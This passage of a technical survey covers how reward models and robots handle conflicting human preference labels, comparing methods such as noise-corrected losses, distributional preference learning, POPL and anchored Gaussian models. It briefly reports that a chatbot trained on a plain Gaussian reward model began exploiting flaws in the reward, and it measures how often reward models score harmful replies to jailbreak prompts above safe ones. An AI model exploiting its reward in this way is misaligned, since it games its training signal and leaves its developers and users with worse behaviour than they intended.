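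In three tasks with a physical arm, rewards learned this way were closer to the true reward than those from a neural network trained on whole demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were slightly but not significantly less accurate than an expert's, and far better than random ones.

The method can add a feature that the robot's reward lacks, but only if the robot's raw data contain the necessary information. Here the data were the positions of joints and objects and the orientation of the hand. The researchers had to train on either positions or orientations, because the network found false patterns when it had both. A delivery robot that can't sense handles couldn't learn about them from traces. Handles also don't suit traces because a door is either push or pull, with nothing in between.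 Bobu and colleagues expect people to find such features cumbersome to teach, and abstract ones such as comfort perhaps impossible.

They also assume that a person who has just made a correction knows what it was about. Their study didn't test this, because participants taught features the researchers had described to them. If the low β came from a careless push, the robot would ask for ten lessons in a feature that doesn't exist.

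### Asking for a reason in words

An earlier method asks "why?" instead. Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016), in *Coactive Critiquing*, designed a system that plans things such as trips. It proposes a plan, the user improves it, and the system adjusts its weights to favour the improved version. Before each adjustment, it checks whether any set of weights **w** ranks every improved plan *x̄* above the original *x*:

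$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big[\Phi(\bar x)-\Phi(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{for every pair so far.}$$

If none does, the system asks why the latest improvement is better, and turns the answer into a new feature.

Suppose the only features are the numbers of museums and parks, and a user replaces a park with a museum in January and a museum with a park in July. The first change requires a higher weight for museums and the second requires a higher weight for parks, so no weights fit both. The user explains that they prefer indoor activities in winter, and adding a feature for indoor activities in winter resolves the conflict.

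A user who made one of the swaps by mistake would trigger the same question. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that with a noisy user, the system might ask in every round, although this didn't happen in their tests. They also tried a more sophisticated rule that estimated whether noise or a missing feature was the more likely cause of a conflict, but it didn't improve the results. The simulated users were a weak test of that rule, because the noise in their preferences had only a tenth of the spread of the preferences.

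The method's performance guarantee treats noise and missing features alike. Let regret be how far a proposed plan falls short of the best one. After *T* rounds, the average regret is at most

$$\frac{2R\,\lVert \mathbf{w}^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\xi_t+\eta_t),$$

where **w**\* is the user's true weights, *R* limits the size of the feature list, and α now measures how much users improve each plan. The first term shrinks as the rounds go by. In the second, ξ<sub>*t*</sub> is the effect of the user's mistakes in round *t* and η<sub>*t*</sub> is the effect of the missing features. These effects simply add up, and more rounds don't necessarily reduce their average. Asking for reasons can reduce η<sub>*t*</sub> but not ξ<sub>*t*</sub>.

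In a simulation with 50 relevant features, the system started with two and acquired about 30. The median user had a perfect proposal after 41 rounds, compared with 11 rounds for a system that had all 50 from the start. Systems restricted to a fixed 80% of the features or fewer never produced a perfect proposal for the median user. The simulated users could always give a relevant reason, though not always the most important one, and the researchers assumed an interface that translates reasons into features.

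Language models can now translate a person's demonstrations and corrections into features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a model uses a person's demonstration to name a missing feature and then writes code to compute it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" Its language model can add a laptop feature, broaden it to all electronics and remove features that no longer matter.

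In seven simulated navigation tasks, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The earlier method, which can only add features, fell to 0.59 in two of them. Twelve people who typed corrections for a simulated arm also rated the newer method higher for understanding their intent, but the researchers had chosen the preferences they were correcting towards, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. According to the paper, the language model's common sense breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the hardest for designers to anticipate. The method also assumes that the person has correctly identified what is wrong, so a mistaken correction could add a useless feature.

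### Asking about features that people taught badly

*Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, presents Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), in which a robot asks about features it already represents but has learned badly. ASQ can't discover a feature that the robot doesn't represent.

People who demonstrate a task may pay attention to some features and neglect others, so ASQ gives each feature *i* its own rationality coefficient:

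$$P(\xi \mid \theta,\beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

The demonstrations depend only on the products β<sub>*i*</sub>θ<sub>*i*</sub>. A product near zero can mean that the person doesn't care about the feature (θ<sub>*i*</sub> is near zero) or that they care but didn't attend to it (β<sub>*i*</sub> is near zero). More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two.

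ASQ works in four steps:

1. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.
2. For each remaining feature, the robot measures how much its value varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variance with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator did or did not pursue the feature, and picks the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances.
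3. It names those features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. For example, it says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.
4. It learns from both sets of demonstrations, giving the named features a low β in the original set and a high β in the new one. For the other features, it does the reverse.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more in response to the robot's questions. With one neglected feature, ASQ recovered the reward better than asking about random features in all four cases, and did nearly as well as a version given the identity of the neglected feature. With two neglected features, its advantage depended on which two they were. It still performed well when the researchers added four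 irrelevant objects.

The researchers then tested the question, but not the detection step, with 12 people and a physical arm. The robot asked for three demonstrations in each of two tasks. Before asking, it gave no guidance, showed the path it would take, or named the neglected feature, always correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward's performance rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its path.

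These differences are statistically significant but small, and most of the benefit came from step 4. Without the separate β values, the demonstrations that followed a named feature lowered performance by 0.017. When the researchers applied those values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The paper argues that a robot can justify the values only if it has told people what to focus on. That is reasonable, but it means the question helped mainly by telling the robot how to interpret the answers.

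The question also led people to give conflicting demonstrations. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as possible. The standard deviation of that feature across participants was 0.137, compared with 0.062 without guidance, though the average barely changed. A learner that pooled these demonstrations might have treated different interpretations of the question as noise.

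The study told participants that all four features mattered, so it didn't test whether a question can separate indifference from inattention. The paper suggests first asking people whether a feature matters, but even that wouldn't reveal a feature missing from the list. If someone keeps the cup away from the laptop only when the laptop is open, the distance will vary widely. The robot will then ask about distance, although the missing feature is whether the laptop is open.

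### What the questions demand of people

ASQ's question made little difference to people's effort. Demonstrations took about 17 seconds each, and neither the time nor the reported workload differed significantly between conditions. Five people preferred hearing the feature named, five preferred seeing the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance.

*Asking Smarter Questions*, an October 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two paths. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards its estimates for neglected ones and picks pairs of paths that differ in those. In simulation, performance after five questions was on average 13% better than with a standard method of choosing questions. In a study with 12 people, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward further and made the questions easier to answer.

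People who answered these questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, against 31.7 for the people who had given ASQ's demonstrations. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not significant. Focusing on one feature also has drawbacks. When only one feature was neglected, simulated performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. Some participants disliked having to ignore the rest of the task.

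All these methods depend on people knowing what they responded to. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared how much weight people said they gave each attribute of their options with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. This is encouraging for methods like ASQ, which ask about features on a list, but naming a feature that isn't on any list is probably harder.

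People may also invent reasons for feedback they gave by mistake. Coactive critiquing assumes that the user can always give a relevant reason, and feature-expansive reward learning assumes that there is a feature to teach. Neither lets the user answer "I made a mistake". Adding that option would let a single question help separate noise from missing context. The VariErr annotators withdrew some of their own labels, so people do admit some mistakes.

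Designers can check a stated reason the same way as an automatically selected feature, by testing whether it predicts other answers. Suppose the overseer says the refused doors were pull doors. The robot can't sense handles, but a caretaker who hasn't seen the overseer's answers can mark all 30 doors on a map. If the 9 pull doors are exactly the 9 refused ones, random errors would produce that match only about once in 14 million times. The robot can then use the map in place of a sensor.

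## Reward models trained on conflicting preferences

A robot can ask its overseer a question, but developers often train a reward model on a dataset whose raters they can no longer reach. They then have to choose a training method that assumes a cause for the conflicting labels. If they assume noise, they correct the loss so that the model learns what the labels would have been without mistakes. If they assume missing context, they either add the missing variable to the model's input or let the model represent a range of preferences.

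Suppose seven raters in ten prefer response *a* to response *b*, and three prefer *b*. A standard Bradley-Terry model learns a reward gap of 0.85 whether the disagreement comes from rater noise or missing context. Alternatives to this model differ in how they treat the three raters who prefer *b*.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

The simplest noise model assumes that raters first choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and that a fraction ε of their labels then flip to the opposite answer. If *p* is the probability that an unflipped label favours *a*, the probability that the recorded label does so is

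$$P(\text{recorded } a \succ b) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) replace *p* in the loss with this probability. They prove that if the flip rates are right, minimising the corrected loss on unlimited flipped labels gives the same model as minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones.

An older method, label smoothing, counts each label as a fraction 1 − ε of a vote for the recorded answer and ε of a vote for the other. It moves the reward gap in the opposite direction:

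| Assumed flip rate | Fitted *p*, smoothing | Gap, smoothing | Fitted *p*, correction | Gap, correction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1.00 | no limit |

At an assumed flip rate of 30%, the corrected model learns the same unlimited reward gap as it would from unanimous raters. This recovers what the raters meant if the three dissenters made mistakes, but it discards the dissenters' preference if they consistently prefer *b*. Smoothing favours the majority less strongly, but only because it pulls every pair towards a tie.

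Real mistakes are probably more common on some pairs than on others, so Xu and colleagues predict a flip rate for each pair. The prediction uses the length of the responses, the text's improbability under the language model, and the rewards implied by the model's current training. When the predicted rate exceeds 50%, training can push the model towards the answer the rater rejected.

They tested this by flipping up to 40% of the labels in a training set called UltraFeedback and tuning a small language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows how often the rewards implied by the tuned model ranked two responses correctly on a clean test set:

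| Flipped labels | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Fixed-rate correction | Rate estimated per pair |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The strong results in the last column depend on how the researchers created the flips. They computed a score from the features of each pair and flipped every pair whose score exceeded a threshold, so the same kinds of pairs always had reversed labels. People who consistently wanted something different from long answers could have produced similar data, and the method would then have reversed their preferences just as efficiently. The flips count as noise in this experiment because the researchers know they introduced them.

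### Estimating reliability from the labels

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, estimate the error rate during training instead of assuming it. They suppose that a single collective preference lies behind all the labels and that rater *k* reports it correctly with probability η<sub>*k*</sub>, the rater's reliability. As in the Dawid-Skene model, an expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between two steps. If *p* is now the model's current probability that the rater's choice matches the collective preference, the probability that the label is correct is

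$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

The algorithm then trains the chatbot with weight *w* on the recorded choice and 1 − *w* on the opposite one. It also moves η<sub>*k*</sub> towards the average *w* of that rater's labels.

Cao and colleagues added this procedure to four training methods, tested each on two language models, and found higher win rates in every case. The largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares chatbot answers, was from 28.5% to 35.5% after adjusting for answer length. That result used an initial reliability of 0.9. The same model scored about 31% with initial values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, so well over half of the gain depended on starting at 0.9.

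The datasets didn't identify the raters, so the main experiments treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. The procedure therefore estimated an overall noise level and could not distinguish careless raters from careful ones. In a separate test with two simulated annotators, the researchers added increasing noise to one annotator's labels, and the estimated reliabilities closely tracked how often each annotator agreed with GPT-4o.

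Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the collective preference exactly. This is a strong condition because the model must find the right explanation of the labels before it estimates reliability, even when another explanation fits equally well. In the 70–30 example, the labels fit both a 70% collective preference with perfect raters and a unanimous preference with 70% reliable raters.

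To see what happens to a consistent minority when raters are identified, suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to the majority's answer on every pair. One rater agrees with the majority on seven pairs in ten and sincerely prefers the other answer on the rest. The rater's estimated reliability settles at 75%. On the pairs where they dissent,

$$w = \frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25} = 0.25.$$

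Training counts each of these labels as a quarter of a vote for the answer the rater chose and three-quarters of a vote for the one they rejected. Cao and colleagues accept that people can legitimately disagree, but argue that such disagreement is equivalent to noise for a method that learns one collective preference. Such a method can't represent the difference, but treating the disagreement as noise doesn't make the resulting chatbot any better for the minority.

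### Correcting for who gives feedback

These corrections assume that the labels are a fair sample of what people think. Volunteered feedback usually isn't, because users respond more often when they feel strongly. *CausalRM* (2026) describes a method for training reward models on such feedback. One part of its loss reweights each label using its propensity, the probability that a user would give feedback on that response. The other part models how annotation errors arise and is provably equivalent to the ordinary loss on error-free labels.

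Suppose 700 users mildly like an answer and 300 strongly dislike it. If 5% of the first group and 50% of the second leave feedback, the developers receive 35 likes and 150 dislikes, an approval rate of 19%. Dividing each label by its propensity, the probability that the user leaves feedback, multiplies the likes by 20 and the dislikes by 2, which restores the original counts of 700 and 300.

In this example, reweighting reduces a vocal minority to its true share of users, and it would also increase the share of a quiet one. Reweighting works only if the propensity to leave feedback varies with something the developers record, such as how often a person uses the product. If they know only that 18.5% of users leave feedback, every label gets the same weight and the approval rate stays at 19%. Reweighting also can't represent people who never respond, since they leave no labels to weight.

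Reweighting also doesn't resolve the original ambiguity. Even in a representative sample, 30% of users dislike the answer, and the noise correction may treat their dislike as error. The noise correction can therefore remove the proper weight that reweighting gives a minority in the same loss.

### Why standard training counts votes

A standard reward model has to give each response a single score, even when raters disagree because of missing context. Siththaranjan and colleagues derived that score, assuming that raters compare every pair of responses equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the model can give each response any reward.

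Let *p(a, b)* be the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, with *p(a, a)* set to ½, and let *û(a)* be the fitted reward of *a*. For one pair, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss is the predicted share minus the observed share. The reward of *a* affects every comparison that includes *a*, so at the minimum these differences must add up to zero:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b).$$

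The left side applies the same function, *F*(*t*) = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> σ(*t* − *û(b)*), to the reward of every option. Since *F* increases with *t*, an option with a larger sum on the right has a higher reward. Dividing that sum by the number of options gives the option's Borda count, its average probability of being preferred to an option drawn at random. The model therefore ranks options by Borda count. Regularisation adds another increasing term to the left side, so it doesn't change the order.

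The Borda count is an old voting rule, and it can reject the option with the highest average utility. In an example from the paper, users choose among three answers without making any mistakes:

| Share of users | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

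The fitted rewards are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, so training favours B. Yet A has more than twice B's average utility, and 60% of users prefer A to each of the others. B gets the highest reward because it beats C 90% of the time.

If C were not in the dataset, A would win, so the ranking depends on which other answers the developers happened to include. The ranking also rewards dishonesty. If a third of A's supporters falsely said they preferred C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.53 and A would win.

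The Borda count in effect replaces the utility a person assigns to an option with the share of options they rank below it. A user who values option A at 10 has no more influence than one who values it at 3.1, if both rank it above the same options. This limits the power of people with extreme preferences, which may be desirable, but it also doesn't account for how much a low-income student needs to hear about a Pell Grant.

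Standard training implicitly ranks options by Borda count, which can still be correct if the conflict is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average utility give the same ranking when the hidden variable adds independent noise to every option, drawn from the same reasonably shaped distribution. Standard training can go wrong when the hidden variable affects some options differently from others, as real context usually does.

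Developers could also keep the pairwise shares and apply a different voting rule. The Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority, would pick A here. No rule can always recover average utility, because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. If half of users prefer *b* to *a* and the other half prefer *a*, the shares are the same whether *b*'s supporters gain 3 points and its opponents lose 1, or its supporters gain 1 and its opponents lose 3.

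### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model outputs a distribution of values for each response instead of one number. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. A response that people value very differently should get a wide distribution. To summarise the effect of hidden context on a dataset, they calculate

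$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means across responses}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within a response}}.$$

A low value means that much of the variation in value is not explained by the responses themselves.

The researchers tested DPL on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A model trained on both parts of the data could usually tell from the prompt which standard applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard, so that the prompt no longer revealed which one applied. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

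They then collected jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scores the harmful response higher:

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
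| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL alone slightly raised the jailbreak rate. The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its mean. A helpful but harmful response has a high mean and a wide spread, so its bottom 1% is low. The experiment tested only how reward models rank prepared answers, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

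*r*² fell when the two standards were mixed. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for both together. The version with ten values gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A value of 0.53 can therefore come from either a mixed or an unmixed dataset, depending on the version. Careless raters would also lower *r*², so it is useful for comparing similar datasets, but a single value can't show whether a dataset mixes standards.

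The same ambiguity affects the risk-averse score. It protects users when the spread reflects a conflict between helpfulness and harm, but it penalises good technical answers when the spread comes from raters who found them hard to judge.

### What separate distributions lose

DPL gives each response its own distribution but doesn't record which values belong to the same people. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that this discards lasting rater identity. Suppose two equally large groups value three states as follows:

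| Group | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

DPL learns that every state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A plan that visits A and B then looks the same as one that visits B and C. But the first gives group 1 two points and group 2 nothing, while the second gives each group one point.

Their method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), instead keeps a set of complete reward functions or policies. It starts with random candidates and shuffles the recorded preferences. It removes the candidates that violate the first preference, then those that violate the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the preferences run out. If every remaining candidate violates a preference, POPL keeps them all and moves on. It repeats the selection with new random orders, makes small random changes to the winners and starts again. Different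 orders favour different groups, so the final set can contain a good reward function for each group without group labels.

In a small maze, some simulated raters wanted an agent to use the upper door and others wanted it to use the lower one. POPL found policies for both groups, while a method that trained several policies in the standard way found policies for only one group. In another test, the researchers needed additional preferences from a particular group, equal to 2% of the training set, to pick a reward function for that group.

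Without risk aversion, POPL's jailbreak rate was 17.6%, lower than that of any DPL model. Scoring by the bottom tenth of its reward functions reduced the rate to 15.0%, compared with 13.4% for the best risk-averse DPL model. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that rater identity isn't needed to judge the risk of a single answer. It matters for sequences of actions and for adapting a chatbot to one person.

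POPL makes the opposite assumption to the noise corrections, because its proof that each group's best policy survives the selection holds only if no rater makes mistakes. A mistake early in the random order can remove every correct candidate if some other candidate agrees with the mistaken label. The final set may then include a reward function that doesn't match any real group's preferences.

### Fixing the variance with anchors

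The mean-and-variance version of DPL is a Gaussian reward model. It treats the value of response *y* as a draw from a normal distribution with mean *r(y)* and standard deviation *s(y)*, so the probability that a rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

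Fang and colleagues point out two changes that leave all these probabilities the same. Adding a constant to every mean cancels out in the numerator. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number cancels out in the fraction. Comparisons therefore can't determine whether a standard deviation is 1 or 100. (The *r*² of Siththaranjan and colleagues escapes this problem, because it is a ratio of variances.)

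Their remedy, published in May 2026, is to add two labels for each response, which record whether its value reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. They call these labels anchors, although they are unrelated to the anchor points used to measure error rates. Under the model, the probability of reaching threshold τ<sub>*k*</sub> is

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Writing *z<sub>k</sub>* for Φ⁻¹(*q<sub>k</sub>*) turns this into two linear equations, *r* − τ₁ = *s z*₁ and *r* − τ₂ = *s z*₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

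$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements of a response reach the first and 50% reach the second, then *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is 0, so both the mean and the standard deviation are 1. If 69% of judgements of another response reach the first and 50% reach the second, *z*₁ is 0.5 and *z*₂ is 0, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. A single threshold at 1 would not have distinguished these responses.

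Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. The table shows the accuracy of those using a one-billion-parameter language model on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher. The last column gives the range across three sources of anchors.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority label | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
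|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

Without anchors, the Gaussian model was no better overall than Bradley-Terry, which suggests that an extra variance helps little unless something constrains it. With anchors, it usually did better, but the gain varied. On a second benchmark, the best anchored model beat Bradley-Terry with vote shares by at most 1.3 percentage points. For an eight-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, anchors made almost no difference on RewardBench. Scores were 87.6% to 88.8% with anchors and 88.2% without them.

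The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot trained with the plain Gaussian model soon began to exploit flaws in the reward, while the one trained with anchors kept performing well. A larger reward model, not people, judged the quality of the answers.

All three sets of anchors came from models rather than people. An existing reward model produced one set, and DeepSeek language models produced the other two by scoring each answer on six qualities. Fang and colleagues placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores. The existing reward model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, far above the small models it helped to train, so some of the improvement may come from copying a better judge. But one three-billion-parameter model reached 83.8% with anchors from a judge that scored 81.7%, so copying doesn't explain all of the improvement.

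The source of the anchors also affects what the variance means. The proof requires the anchors to come from the same distribution of values as the raters' choices. In practice, each response got one score from each judge, and these scores contain no disagreement between people, so the fitted standard deviation partly reflects how hard it is to predict the judge's score from the text. Human votes still affect the standard deviation through the comparisons, but the researchers discarded evenly split pairs, where the conflict was greatest. In PersonalLLM, the votes came from ten reward models instead of people.

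Perfect human anchors would identify the total variance, but not how much of it comes from noise and how much from context. If a response reaches the high threshold in half of all judgements, half the raters might always place it above the threshold and half always below, or every rater might change their mind from one day to the next. Both populations give the same *q*₂, and with suitable values they can give the same *q*₁ and the same comparisons, but repeat labels from the same raters would tell them apart.

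### Giving the reward model the context

If developers know the missing variable, they can add it to the reward model's input. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) does this with a bilinear reward, in which a description of the person, *x*, interacts with the features of the query and answer, φ(*s*, *a*):

$$r(x,s,a) = x^{\top}\Theta\,\varphi(s,a).$$

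The matrix Θ determines how much each personal characteristic changes the value of each feature. Suppose half the raters like long answers (*x* = 1) and half dislike them (*x* = −1), and the reward gap between a long and a short answer is 2 for the first group and −2 for the second. Without *x*, the ratings split evenly and the model learns a gap of zero. With *x*, it predicts that 88% of the first group will choose the long answer and 88% of the second group will choose the short one. The context explains most of the conflict, and the remaining 12% in each group is noise under the Bradley-Terry formula.

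The context can also be a fact about the situation. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that context often changes how important a feature is without changing the underlying preference. For example, a person who always values safety over efficiency may care a great deal how close a robot goes to a hot stove but not care when the stove is cold. Their method learns the preference separately from the importance of each feature, so the robot doesn't have to learn a new reward from scratch for every situation. In a 12-person study, participants could teach it their own contextual preferences.

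Raters can supply missing context by explaining their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) uses people's stated reasons to help a reward model ignore features that merely accompany what those people want. When test conditions differed from training, the model's reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the comparison methods. As with robots that ask for a reason, this method relies on people giving their real reasons.

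A reward model can infer a rater's preferences from examples when nobody has described the rater. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) presents a reward model that reads a few of a person's earlier choices and adapts without retraining. The paper argues that yes-or-no choices alone limit this approach and proves that adding response times makes the reward parameters identifiable. Response times can help because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. But a distracted rater may also take longer, so the usefulness of response times depends on a correct model of how people spend their time.

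Supplying context doesn't generally remove all the conflict. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) allows for this by mapping each context to a distribution of preferences instead of a single one. In its experiments, this method predicted the distribution of choices in new contexts more accurately than four alternatives. A model that assumed one preference per context would treat the remaining variation in choices as error.

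In the repeat-label test by Abercrombie and colleagues, lasting differences between people accounted for only 23% of the disagreement. Even a reward model with each rater's identity as an input could not have explained the rest. This figure is only a rough guide, since the test used contested text labels and the share may differ for preferences between chatbot answers.

A system can also have the right context and apply it in the wrong situation. *PairPref* (September 2026), a benchmark, gives language models a user's preference and two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where it shouldn't. Eight models got both situations right for 24% to 66% of pairs when selecting suitable replies, but for only 4% to 18% when writing their own. In their written answers, they most often used the preference in both situations, even for pairs where they had selected the right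 replies.

In one case, a user who preferred pour-over coffee could only get coffee from an urn, and the chatbot told them to skip the urn and visit another shop later. A reward model could face the same conflict in its training feedback. If its input includes the user's taste for pour-over but not what is available, it will receive a yes for recommending pour-over on one occasion and a no on another.
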